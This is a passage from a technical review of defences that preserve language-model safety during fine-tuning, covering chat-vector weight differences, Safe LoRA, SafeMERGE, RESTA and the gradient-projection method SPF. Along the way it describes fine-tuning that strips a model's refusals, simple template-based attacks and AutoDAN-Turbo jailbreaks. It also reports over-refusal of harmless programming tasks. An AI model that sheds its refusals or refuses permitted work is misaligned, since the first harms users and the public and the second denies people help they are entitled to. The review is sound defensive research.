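| Fine-tuning and chat vector | 7.86 | 48.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning and half the chat vector | 7.89 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

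The first two rows show most clearly that V is a mixture. Halving the vector stopped the English answers, but it also removed much of the model's ability to follow instructions and most of its safety. Scaling V changes everything in it together, so no single scale would keep the refusals and drop the rest. Some of the unsafe answers in the second row may be failures to follow instructions, since a model that merely continues an insulting prompt will produce more insults. The last row looks better mainly because fine-tuning had already taught the model to answer safely in Chinese.

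Later work has used the same subtraction for purposes unrelated to safety. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) adds V back to a base model after further pretraining to restore instruction-following. *GIFT* (2026) describes two methods that carry such differences from one version of a model to the next, such as from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) adds the difference between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word at a time. The paper tests the resulting model on instruction-following, mathematics and coding. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) transfers reasoning using the difference between a model trained to reason and its pretrained version.

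V may also reflect lost knowledge. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) builds on an earlier experiment in which a model with only part of V added to its base weights did better on a question-answering task. The researchers who ran that experiment conjectured that instruction tuning degrades some of the knowledge from pretraining. If they are right, a defence that treats V as a guide to safe updates would also favour some directions that reflect this loss.

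### Where safety overlaps with format and helpfulness

The chat template is harder to separate from safety than language or reasoning are. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the template region, the fixed text between the user's instruction and the first word of the answer. They hypothesize that aligned models rely too heavily on information gathered in this region when deciding whether a request is safe. They call this "template-anchored safety alignment" and consider it a key reason why fairly simple attacks get past refusals.

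*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports part of this account. It reports that hidden states at the assistant header, the part of the template that marks the start of the model's turn, carry strong safety signals that a linear classifier can easily detect. This held across Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. When the researchers reinserted the header partway through a harmful answer, the signal became clearer the further the answer had gone.

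These findings concern hidden states and behaviour, not weight differences. But the aligned model learns to use the template during post-training, so that learning is part of V. If refusals depend on the template, removing the formatting part of V could also remove some of what produces refusals.

The prompt can also change how safe a fine-tuned model is while its weights stay the same. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use, instead of the common practice of using the same template both times. In their experiments on school mathematics, medical dialogues and general instructions, this significantly reduced the rise in unsafe behaviour and in some cases almost eliminated it. Safe LoRA's cosine score for an adapter doesn't depend on the prompt the user later adds, so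 it cannot reflect this effect.

Safety and helpfulness may also share parts of the network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, restored 90 percent of safety performance by intervening on about 5 percent of neurons. The most important neurons for safety and helpfulness overlapped significantly, but the two behaviours needed different activation patterns. Such a network could store both behaviours in many of the same weights, so even a perfect record of the safety training might give a subspace that is also important for helpful answers.

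### A difference that contains only safety training

A cleaner V would come from two checkpoints that differ only in refusal training. A defender could fine-tune the aligned model on harmful prompts with safe answers, then subtract the original aligned weights from the fine-tuned ones. The subtraction would cancel whatever the two models share, including most of their instruction-following and chat format.

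The result would still contain more than safety, because the model learns the length and style of the safe answers along with the refusals. The difference also reflects only the extra safety training, and a model that already refuses most harmful requests has little left to learn from it. Its original refusals may come from different directions.

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on a few harmful examples until it lost its refusals, then used the result in place of the base model. This reference model has already had instruction tuning, so the difference should contain much less of it. After projection, the harmfulness scores were nearly the same as with the V computed from the base model. However, the adapter in this test was trained only on harmful data, so projection may have erased the adapter in both cases. That is especially likely with the harmful reference, because brief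 fine-tuning gives a smaller V and therefore a smaller C.

A comparison in *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on the mixture. The method computes Safe LoRA's cosine score for each layer of a fine-tuned adapter, then replaces the low-scoring layers with a weighted average of that adapter and a second one trained only on safety data. For Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, they built the safety subspace once with the base model and once with a model tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections were identical, and the differences were mainly in how the threshold τ was scaled. The paper gives no figures for the overlap.

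Under the settings in an earlier version of the paper, safety tuning on 500 examples reduced Qwen-2's rate of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, from 18.2 to 6.8 percent. But the meaning of the comparison depends on which weights Djuhera and colleagues subtracted from which, and they do not specify this in the appendix. Two versions are plausible.

- **Safety-tuned minus base.** This equals the ordinary V plus the small change from 500 examples. The two matrices would be almost the same, so nearly identical projections would be no surprise and would provide no evidence about mixing.
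- **Safety-tuned minus aligned.** This is the safety-only difference. Agreement with the ordinary V would then be informative, because the two matrices would come from very different training.

The wording leaves it unclear whether the safety-tuned model replaced the base model or the aligned model. The earlier version calls the two approaches "Base Model Projection" and "Safety Model Projection", which suggests that the safety-tuned model replaced the base model. The current version adds that an off-the-shelf instruct model is "not sufficient", which makes more sense if the safety-tuned model replaced the aligned model. Yet the same paragraph describes instruct models as sufficiently aligned for the purpose.

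The remark about τ fits the safety-only difference better, as a calculation from the definition of the score shows. For an update unrelated to V, the score depends only on V's singular values and is roughly

Σσᵢ² / √(m Σσᵢ⁴),

where m is the number of rows. If V has k equal non-zero singular values, this is √(k/m). Djuhera and colleagues' earlier settings used rank-8 adapters for safety tuning, so a safety-only difference would have at most eight non-zero singular values. For Qwen-2's query matrices, which have 3,584 rows, the score would be about 0.05 at most. If all 3,584 singular values were equal, the score would be 1. Replacing the ordinary V with the safety-only difference could therefore lower the scores considerably and require a new threshold. Adding a small change to the ordinary V would hardly affect them.

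If Djuhera and colleagues did use the safety-only difference, their result could mean that mixing matters little, perhaps because safety tuning reuses directions already prominent in V. But the formula also suggests that the cosine score could be insensitive to the mixture. Two matrices with entirely different directions would give an unrelated update the same score if their singular values were spread in the same way. If this spread varied across layers in a similar pattern, both matrices would also select the same layers.

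A control could separate these explanations by keeping the singular values of V in each layer and replacing V's output directions with random ones. If the randomised matrix gave the same selection of layers, that selection would not depend on the safety content of V.

One result suggests that the choice of layers matters. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by Euclidean distance instead of the cosine score, Qwen-2's rate of unsafe answers on DirectHarm rose from 8.2 to 15.8 percent, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 72.9 to 45.3 percent. But the model scored 58.4 percent in mathematics before any fine-tuning, and a poor choice of layers does not easily explain a score well below that. Djuhera and colleagues also do not report how many layers each measure selected in this test.

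### Separating the training stages

Published intermediate checkpoints offer a more direct way to separate the components of V. The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints from several stages of post-training for its Tülu and OLMo models. Huang and colleagues used one of these, a Tülu 2 model, and found that its difference from Llama-2 transferred chat ability about as well as the official chat model's difference did, scoring 6.85 against 7.03. They did not test the stages separately.

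Let W₀ be the base weights, W₁ the weights after supervised training on example answers, and W₂ the weights after training on human preferences. Then

V = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁).

This split is exact and takes no extra training. A researcher could add each part to the base model separately and measure instruction-following and refusals, as in the chat vector experiments. To compare the subspaces, let the columns of U₁ and U₂ be the k strongest output directions of the two parts. The overlap ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²_F/k is 1 if the subspaces are the same and about k/m if they are unrelated. Each part could then replace V in the same defence. For Safe LoRA, the researcher would first have to rescale the parts to the same Frobenius norm, because otherwise C would shrink updates more for the smaller part.

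However, training stages do not correspond neatly to behaviours. Developers often mix refusals with ordinary instructions in the first stage, and preference data can reward both helpfulness and caution. A sharper test would train the same stage with and without the safety examples, then subtract the second set of weights from the first. Changing the order of the data also changes the final weights, so the test would also need two runs that differ only in data order to measure this variation. Only a difference clearly larger than this variation could count as the effect of safety training.

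### When the mixture does harm

The harm from mixing safety with other changes depends on whether a defence projects updates onto the subspace or off it. In the earlier example, V = diag(0.5, 0.1, 0), an update might change instruction-following in the first coordinate and refusal in the second, and add a new skill in the third. The table lists which of these changes remain after each projection.

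| Subspace | Projection onto it keeps | Projection off it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only difference | Refusal | Instruction-following, new skill |
| Full column space of V | Instruction-following, refusal | New skill |
| V truncated at 95 percent | Instruction-following | Refusal, new skill |

If the update weakens refusals, the damage survives wherever the table lists refusal. For projection off the subspace, the safety-only difference is ideal because it blocks the damage and keeps the rest of the update. The full column space of V also blocks the damage, but it prevents the model from learning other things, such as a new answer format. Truncating V is worst because it blocks the useful change to instruction-following and lets the damage through, since the safety direction was too weak to survive the truncation.

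Making V purer does not necessarily improve projection onto its subspace. Projecting onto a safety-only difference would discard the new skill and keep the damage to safety, since projection treats an update and its negative alike. If V also contains instruction-following, projection keeps updates that strengthen it, and these can be harmful too. Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples teaches a model to do whatever the user asks, which is an extreme form of following instructions. Yang and colleagues measured very low cosine similarity between harmful updates and V, but this does not rule out the problem, because an update can lie entirely inside the column space of V and still be perpendicular to V.

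Mixing matters less if a defence uses V only to choose layers. In SafeMERGE, the added safety comes from the second adapter, and V is used only to find the layers where that adapter will help. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Qwen-2 gave 25.3 percent unsafe answers on DirectHarm. Safe LoRA reduced this to 22.3 percent and SafeMERGE to 8.2 percent, with accuracies of 74.4 and 72.9 percent respectively. SafeMERGE's rate is below the 18.2 percent measured before fine-tuning because the second adapter had extra safety training.

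## When no base checkpoint is available

A weight difference needs two checkpoints, and developers don't always publish both. Hsu and colleagues made the official base model their default because most open models in 2024 came with one. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trains adapters on base models and moves them to the instruct versions. It could do this only for Qwen, Gemma and Llama, the models in its tests with a public base checkpoint. Without a base checkpoint, a defender has to use another checkpoint in its place or compute the subspace some other way.

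### Missing, mixed and uncertain bases

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 without base versions. The model card for *gpt-oss-120b* lists two models, both post-trained, that work correctly only with OpenAI's own chat format. *Introducing gpt-oss* adds that the post-training resembled that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. This gives a rough idea of what V would contain, but V can't be computed without the base weights.

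The smaller gpt-oss model can't serve as a reference for the larger one because subtraction needs matrices of the same shape. The smaller model has 24 layers with 32 experts each (an expert is a subnetwork that processes only some of the tokens), while the larger one has 36 layers with 128 experts each. Even a published base might give only an approximate V for part of the network. OpenAI post-trained the expert weights in a 4-bit format, so subtracting a base in a more precise format would mix rounding error with the effects of training.

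Other developers publish a base model that has already learned from instructions. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, an account of a 400-billion-parameter model, "most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in". Arcee published three checkpoints from the same training run:

- TrueBase, after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, with no instruction data.
- Base, after all 17 trillion tokens, including stages that lowered the learning rate and extended the context length.
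- Preview, which is Base with light post-training.

According to its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* is a checkpoint from before any instruction tuning. Its pretraining data may still include instructions, and Arcee describes only TrueBase as free of them.

Subtracting Base from Preview leaves out whatever the model learned from instructions during pretraining. V could represent safety better as a result if those instructions taught only format and helpfulness, but if they included refusals, the subtraction would cancel part of the safety training. Subtracting TrueBase avoids this problem but adds the effects of 7 trillion tokens of pretraining to V, about 41 percent of the total. TrueBase may therefore give the less useful difference, even though its pretraining data is the purest.

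A derivative model's parent may also be uncertain. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* card names the exact parent, but a family name alone can be ambiguous. For example, *SafeEvo* (2026) uses version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, while *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses version 0.3. A derivative described only as "based on Mistral-7B-Instruct" could come from either. To identify the parent, a user can measure the distance from the derivative's weights to each candidate's. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the true parent should be much closer than the others. This works less well for a merged model, which has several parents.

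### A copy of the aligned model without its refusals

One substitute for the base model is a copy of the aligned model that has lost its refusals through further fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues compared this substitute with Meta's official base model across 11 categories of harm and found the results "extremely close". They concluded that users could rely on the official base model and need not train their own reference. For users without a base model, the same result is evidence for using the substitute instead.

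The substitute changes V considerably. If W_A is the aligned model and W_R is the copy without refusals, then

V = W_A − W_R = −(W_R − W_A).

This difference is the harmful fine-tuning update with its sign reversed, so the column space of V consists of the directions harmful fine-tuning used. Like any safety-only difference, it is much better suited to projection off the subspace than onto it. Safe LoRA projects onto its subspace but still gave low harmfulness scores, probably because its fast substitute C nearly erased the harmful adapter with either reference.

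Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, use the same kind of reference for a different reason. They had the base model for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they argue that the difference between base and aligned weights mixes safety with helpfulness. Their method, RESTA, adds the difference to a fine-tuned model instead of projecting anything. They call the difference a safety vector, δ, and treat the fine-tuned weights as the ideal weights minus λδ, where λ is the unknown amount of safety lost. Adding γδ gives

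ideal weights − (λ − γ)δ.

The damage cancels if γ equals λ. Addition also distinguishes δ from −δ, which projection cannot do. But the defender has to guess λ, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for every task.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on five harmless datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus code and mathematics. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers.

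| Test questions | LoRA | LoRA with RESTA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning with RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 33.57 | 12.17 | 22.16 | 4.34 |
| Three other benchmarks | 18.59 | 5.14 | 9.16 | 1.55 |

The second row is better evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues took some of the questions for building the safety vector from CatQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions. The other three benchmarks show a similar relative improvement without this direct overlap. The fine-tuned models also kept most of their task performance, which can't be tested with a purely harmful adapter.

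*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) found RESTA's default settings insufficient when fine-tuning had severely disrupted a model's alignment, so it strengthened the vector and extended it from the query and value matrices to all linear layers. If a defender makes the reference with adapters, V is zero in every matrix the adapters don't change, and a defence has no subspace to use there.

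This reference also probably does not isolate safety. *LSSF* (2026) divides the effect of harmful fine-tuning into a low-rank loss of safety and a second component that impairs performance on general tasks, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues state that removing refusals preserves general usefulness. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, harmful data lowered Llama-2's MT-Bench score but raised Llama-3's, which suggests that the side effects vary by model. V can therefore contain general ability that the copy lost or, with the sign reversed, ability that it gained. *LSSF* tries to separate safety from general ability by extracting only the low-rank safety components before adding them to the fine-tuned model.

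### A copy with extra safety training

The aligned model can also serve as the reference, with a copy that has had extra safety training as the aligned end. This is the safety-only difference described earlier, which Djuhera and colleagues may have used for SafeMERGE. How much safety information it contains depends on how much the extra training can still improve the aligned model. In *Skin-Deep* (2026), the unmodified Mistral-7B-v0.3 complied with 84 percent of 50 harmful prompts, and the unmodified Qwen-2.5-7B with none. Training on similar prompts would change Mistral's behaviour considerably but Qwen's hardly at all, so for Qwen, V might mostly reflect the wording of the new refusals.

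The starting model does not have to be a base model. *SafeEvo* studied how safety training changes models, and for Mistral it started from the instruct version because the base version didn't reliably follow the instruction format. The extra training may need little data. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports a large reduction in attack success for Mistral-7B-Instruct after eight training steps on 66 statements.

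V can capture excessive caution as well as safety. *Constitutional adapters* tested adapters meant to resist misuse and found that one type often refused ordinary programming tasks when trained on Qwen's instruct version. Adapters trained on the base model and then transferred to the instruct version complied more often. A defence that treats V as purely protective could preserve this tendency to refuse harmless requests.

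If the defender makes either kind of copy with a rank-8 adapter, V has at most eight non-zero singular values, and the exact projector (with a pseudo-inverse) is no longer the identity. However, projecting an unrelated update onto these eight directions out of 4,096 would keep only about 0.2 percent of its squared norm, effectively deleting the update. Removing the update's component along those directions instead would take away only about 0.2 percent, leaving far more room for new skills.

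### A related checkpoint from the same family

Using an existing checkpoint from the same family takes no safety data and no training. It might be an earlier version of the base model or a base from another stage of the same run. Let W_P be the aligned model's true parent, T the change made by its post-training, and W_Q the substitute. Then

V = (W_P + T) − W_Q = T + (W_P − W_Q).

The second term is the mismatch between the two parents, which is unrelated to how the aligned model learned to refuse. For Trinity, using TrueBase instead of Base would add the weight changes from the last 7 trillion tokens of pretraining to this term.

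If the mismatch is three times as large as T and roughly perpendicular to it, T would account for only about 10 percent of V's squared norm. Keeping V's strongest directions would then mostly keep the mismatch, unless T is concentrated in a few very strong directions. V's norm would also be about 3.2 times that of T, which would raise the average factor by which C multiplies an update in the same proportion. The defence could therefore look less destructive to useful skills simply because it projects less strongly.

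Two models with the same architecture but separate pretraining are an even worse match. They can store similar features in different neurons, so subtracting one from the other compares unrelated weights. The difference would be about as large as the weights themselves, and T would be a tiny part of it. A shared family name and matching matrix shapes do not justify the subtraction. The checkpoints should come from the same training run, as close together as possible.

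### The choice of aligned model

Even with the right base model, the aligned model can be a poor reference for safety. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) got poor results from Safe LoRA when they used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model. They replaced it with Zephyr-7B, another chat model built on Mistral-7B, and concluded that projection works only if the aligned model is strong enough.

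Mistral-7B-Instruct's weak refusals may explain the poor results, though Hashemzadeh and colleagues do not say this. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* measured attack success rates of 68 to 81 percent for version 0.3 before any further training. If a model rarely refuses, its weight difference from the base mostly reflects other training. Hsu and colleagues similarly had to project more layers in Llama-3 than in Llama-2 because, they say, Llama-3's weaker alignment made the weight difference less effective.

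Zephyr did not produce good results either. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on five benchmarks.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 14.3 | 31.4 | 40.1 | 17.3 |
| Safe LoRA with Zephyr as the aligned model | 25.1 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 23.9 | 10.0 |
| Zephyr-7B alone | 44.5 | 52.4 | 39.8 | 45.9 | 54.1 |

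Safe LoRA scored below Zephyr on every benchmark and below Mistral-7B on three of the five. If the adapter had been attached to Zephyr, deleting it would have given the better scores in the last row. Hashemzadeh and colleagues label the combination "SafeLoRA + Mistral-7B", which suggests they attached it to Mistral-7B. Projection can weaken a harmful update, but it can't add refusals that the underlying model never had. The experiment is therefore a poor test of Safe LoRA as Hsu and colleagues designed it. It also doesn't show how much Zephyr helped, because the comparison leaves out scores for the version with Mistral-7B-Instruct.

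### Trading the checkpoint for data

Methods based on gradients or activations need only the aligned model and safety data, so there is no reference model to choose. The subspace depends on which prompts the defender collected. For example, if the prompts include no requests about malware, the subspace may miss directions that matter only for refusing such requests.

Two of the substitutes for the base model, a copy with refusals removed and a copy with added safety training, also depend on examples, so Safe LoRA is no longer free of data or training when it uses either one. Only a related checkpoint preserves that advantage. This dependence may be weaker than it appears, since Bhardwaj and colleagues also reduced unsafe answers in Chinese and Vietnamese with the safety vector built for their English tests. However, the test questions were translations of CatQA, so this is evidence of transfer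 between languages more than between kinds of harm.

Who can use each construction depends mainly on access to the weights.

| Who is fine-tuning | Weight difference | Gradients or activations |
|---|---|---|
| Provider that trained the model | Yes, often for separate training stages | Yes, with its own safety data |
| Open-weight user with a public base | Yes, without data | Yes, with safety data |
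| Open-weight user without a base | Only with a substitute | Yes, with safety data |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | No | No |

The provider has the most options because it normally keeps the base model, the intermediate checkpoints and the safety data. It could use a weight difference to correct a customer's finished adapter without using the customer's training examples. An open-weight user without the base checkpoint would usually do better to collect safety data than to subtract a checkpoint of uncertain origin, since the two more reliable substitutes require that data.

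A customer who fine-tunes a model through a service that doesn't release the weights can't compute or apply any of these subspaces. The customer can include safety examples in the training data or add a safety prompt after training, but otherwise has to rely on the provider. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, adding safety examples only partly prevented the loss of safety.

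## Gradients of a safety or refusal loss

The safety gradient is the gradient of the loss on safe answers (usually refusals) to harmful prompts. Computing it requires no base checkpoint, and because it depends on the current weights, a defence can recompute it during training, whereas the weight difference V stays fixed.

### The gradient in a single layer

Suppose the model reads a harmful prompt followed by a refusal. The loss ℓ adds up −log p over the tokens of the refusal, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. At token t, a linear layer turns its input xₜ into the output hₜ = Wxₜ. Let δₜ be the gradient of ℓ with respect to hₜ, or how the loss responds to a small change in that output. If the weights change by a small matrix D, the output changes by Dxₜ, and the loss changes to first order by

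Σₜ δₜᵀDxₜ = ⟨Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ, D⟩,

where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The layer's safety gradient is therefore

G = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ.

Every column of G is a combination of the vectors δₜ, so the left singular vectors of G are directions in the output space. The right singular vectors are combinations of the inputs xₜ, so they are directions in the input space.

Each term in the sum has rank one, so the rank of G cannot exceed the number of tokens. Prompt tokens count too, because they affect later tokens through attention. The rank can be much lower. If every token had the same δ, G would equal δ(Σₜ xₜ)ᵀ, which has rank one however varied the inputs are.

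Let G be the gradient of the safety loss, Gᵘ the gradient of the loss on the user's task, and η the learning rate. An ordinary training step changes the weights by −ηGᵘ, so it changes the safety loss by about −η⟨G, Gᵘ⟩. If the inner product is negative, the step raises the safety loss and makes the refusal less likely.

### Projecting off a single refusal

In their study of Llama-3.1 during training on mathematics and database queries, Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence called safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). SPF's only safety data is one request to bypass safety checks, paired with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." Each training step works as follows.

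1. Compute the task gradient from a batch of 64 examples of the user's data.
2. Compute the safety gradient from the single refusal, using the current weights.
3. Take the inner product of the two gradients over the whole model. If it is zero or positive, apply the task gradient unchanged.
4. If it is negative, compute the singular value decomposition of the safety gradient for each weight matrix and keep the k strongest left singular vectors as the columns of U.
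5. Replace the task gradient Gᵘ with Gᵘ − UUᵀGᵘ, which removes the part inside the subspace, and update the weights.

SPF never trains on the refusal, which serves only to test for conflict and to build the projector.

The projection acts on the layer's output side, so it restricts the update for every input. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, removing ten output directions blocks 40,960 of the 16.8 million dimensions in which the matrix can change. A task gradient unrelated to those directions would lose about 0.24 percent of its squared norm. General shrinking of the update is therefore unlikely to explain the effect here, though it could explain much of Safe LoRA's effect.

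The table shows results after five epochs of training. The task score for mathematics is the share of correct answers, and for database queries it is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap. All figures are percentages.

| Training data and model | ASR before | ASR, ordinary | ASR, SPF | Task score before | Task score, ordinary | Task score, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 | – | – | – |
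| 100 harmful examples, Mistral | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 | – | – | – |
| 100 harmful examples, Qwen2.5 | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 | – | – | – |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 70.6 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Database queries, Llama-3.1 | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
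| Database queries, Mistral | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 12.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5 | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 | 78.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

The first three rows, like Safe LoRA's PureBad results, don't show whether the defence is selective or prevents all learning. A mixture of mathematics and harmful examples is a better test. On Llama-3.1, ordinary training on the mixture gave an ASR of 97.4 percent. SPF gave 0.0 percent, and the model still answered 84.7 percent of the mathematics problems correctly. The best competing defence in that comparison, DeepAlign, had an ASR of 1.5 percent and needed 256 safety examples. SPF took 1.61 GPU hours, against 1.26 for ordinary training.

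Zhang and colleagues found that using k = 10 directions was enough to suppress almost all unsafe answers, and they recommend using between 10 and 20. With 100 or 1,000 directions, accuracy in mathematics fell noticeably.

### Whether low rank is a property of safety

Removing so few directions can protect refusals only if the safety gradient is concentrated in them. Zhang and colleagues measured this concentration as the share of each gradient's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) in its strongest components.

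| Components kept | Llama-3.1: safety | Llama-3.1: mathematics | Llama-3.1: queries | Qwen2.5: safety | Qwen2.5: mathematics | Qwen2.5: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 45% | 35% | 90% | 32% | 40% |
| 20 | 92% | 60% | 50% | 95% | 52% | 62% |
| 100 | 96% | 77% | 70% | 98% | 75% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 80% | 100% | 87% | 90% |

The difference is large, and Mistral has the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on a few dominant directions. But the pattern may have another cause, because in the formula for G, short answers contribute few tokens and similar answers contribute similar vectors δₜ.

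Length alone cannot explain the figures. The refusal used in SPF and its prompt total 15 words, or a few dozen tokens with punctuation and the chat template. A gradient from that example alone would have all its energy in the first 100 components. Llama's safety gradient had 2 percent of its energy outside the first 1,000, so it must have come from many examples. But a batch of short refusals has far fewer tokens than a batch of worked mathematics solutions, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many tokens went into each gradient.

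The similar wording of the refusals is a more serious alternative explanation for their concentrated gradient. Near the end of the network, δₜ depends directly on which token the model should predict next, so refusals that repeat the same words produce similar output-side directions. Zhang and colleagues list 14 of their safety examples, in which 12 refusals begin with "I cannot", one with "I can't" and one with "I will not". All but one then add a sentence of advice or principle. Solutions to mathematics problems vary much more. A set of harmless questions with equally short and repetitive answers might give a gradient just as concentrated.

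The paper has no such control, nor does it test refusals of varied length and wording. Its closest experiment varied the subject of the example. Three generic refusals gave nearly the same ASR as a gradient averaged over 64 examples from several categories of harm. An example about one category worked well for that category but did not always protect against the others. These results support using a generic example, but they do not establish the cause of the low rank because all the refusals were worded alike.

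The same problem affects the claim that one example is enough to find the subspace. Zhang and colleagues compared the left singular vectors U₁ from one example with U₂ from a batch, using ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²_F divided by the smaller of the two ranks, and found overlaps consistently above 0.8. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, unrelated subspaces would score only about 0.002 if each had ten directions, but about 0.5 if the batch subspace had 2,000. The paper does not specify how many directions this comparison kept. It also does not report the overlap between a refusal and a harmless answer, which would help separate what refusals have in common from what short answers have in common.

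SPF still achieves a low ASR. A subspace of refusal wording could protect refusals well, because the model has to produce those words to refuse. But it would be narrower than a safety subspace and might do less to protect safe answers that don't look like refusals, such as a supportive reply to someone in distress.

### Why attack success falls below its starting value

SPF left Mistral safer than it was before fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, its ASR was 1.8 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for the original model. SPF also made Mistral more resistant to AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method for finding prompts that get past refusals. The attack succeeded 96.9 percent of the time against the original model and 33.6 percent of the time against the model trained on database queries with SPF.

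Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the conflict test, which treats the two signs of the inner product differently. A projector that only blocked damage would not produce this improvement. If a task's training steps alternately raise and lower the refusal loss by the same amount, the changes cancel under ordinary training. SPF removes the harmful part of the steps that raise the loss and applies the other steps in full, so the loss falls over time.

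The results on harmful data fit this explanation. Gradients from harmful examples conflict strongly with the safety gradient, so few steps should strengthen refusals, and the ASR of all three models ended within half a point of its starting value. Mathematics and database queries produce some steps with a positive inner product, and on those tasks the ASR of every model fell below its starting value.

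The same selection could make a model refuse too much. SPF tends to reduce the loss on one particular refusal, and a model can reduce that loss by refusing harmful requests more reliably or by refusing more often in general. Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Measuring it requires harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The fine-tuned models kept their scores on MMLU and on the trained task, so they did not refuse everything, but those tests contain few prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones.

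In one of the paper's sample answers, the protected model may be imitating SPF's safety example. Asked how to make a pipe bomb, it replied, "Sorry, I can't help you order materials for a pipe bomb." The reply opens the same way as the safety example and refuses something the user had not asked for, whereas the original model worded its refusal differently. However, according to the appendix, this model was first damaged and then repaired by fine-tuning on one example, which is a different procedure from SPF, so the imitation may come from that direct training.

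### Limits of a first-order construction

A gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for the reverse case, protecting general abilities during safety training. An update Δθ leaves a reference loss unchanged to first order if ⟨g, Δθ⟩ = 0, where g is the gradient of that loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use projection to make safety updates orthogonal to the gradients of losses for abilities such as reasoning and coding, and they recompute these gradients every few steps. They describe the result as a first-order property, not a global guarantee. The method is not specific to safety, since the subspace protects whatever loss the user chooses.

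**The gradient is small where the model already refuses well.** At the final layer, the error for the correct token is 1 minus its probability, so a token predicted with probability 0.99 has an error of 0.01 and one predicted with probability 0.10 has an error of 0.90. The gradient of a refusal therefore comes mostly from the tokens to which the model gave low probability. An aligned model may be almost certain to decline a request but unlikely to add "Please follow security guidelines." The gradient's strongest singular vectors could then reflect that sentence more than the decision to refuse. Scaling up the gradient doesn't help, because it leaves the singular vectors unchanged.

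**The gradient changes as the weights move**, so SPF recomputes it at every step. If fine-tuning begins to weaken the refusal, the corresponding errors grow and influence the subspace more. But SPF only uses the recomputed gradient to filter later updates, so it cannot reverse damage. Any recovery has to come from task steps that happen to strengthen refusals.

**Truncation leaves part of the gradient unprotected.** Zhang and colleagues bound the increase in the safety loss at each step by (L_sη²/2)‖PGᵘ‖², where L_s limits how quickly the safety gradient can change and P is the projector I − UUᵀ. The bound has no term linear in η because the proof assumes that the projector removes every first-order effect. SPF keeps only k singular vectors, which miss the part R = G − UUᵀG of the safety gradient, so the projected update still changes the safety loss by about −η⟨R, Gᵘ⟩.

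If the ten directions hold 85 percent of the gradient's energy, R has 15 percent of the gradient's squared norm and about 39 percent of its length. The missing term is proportional to η instead of η², so at the learning rate of 0.00002 that Zhang and colleagues used, it could easily be larger than everything in the bound. It may raise or lower the loss, depending on its sign. A guarantee for the single refusal also does not cover other harmful prompts.

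**The optimiser changes the direction of the update.** The proofs assume plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which adds momentum and rescales each coordinate by its recent gradients. This rescaling can bring back the conflict that the projection removed. For example, a safety gradient of (1, 1) and a projected task gradient of (1, −1) are perpendicular. If the optimiser triples the second coordinate, the task gradient becomes (1, −3), and its inner product with the safety gradient is −2.

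To show that SPF barely slows learning, Zhang and colleagues assume that the safety subspace is random and independent of the task gradient. This assumption is in tension with the finding that motivates their method, that the safety and task gradients often oppose each other. The experiments are better evidence than this theorem that SPF preserves accuracy.

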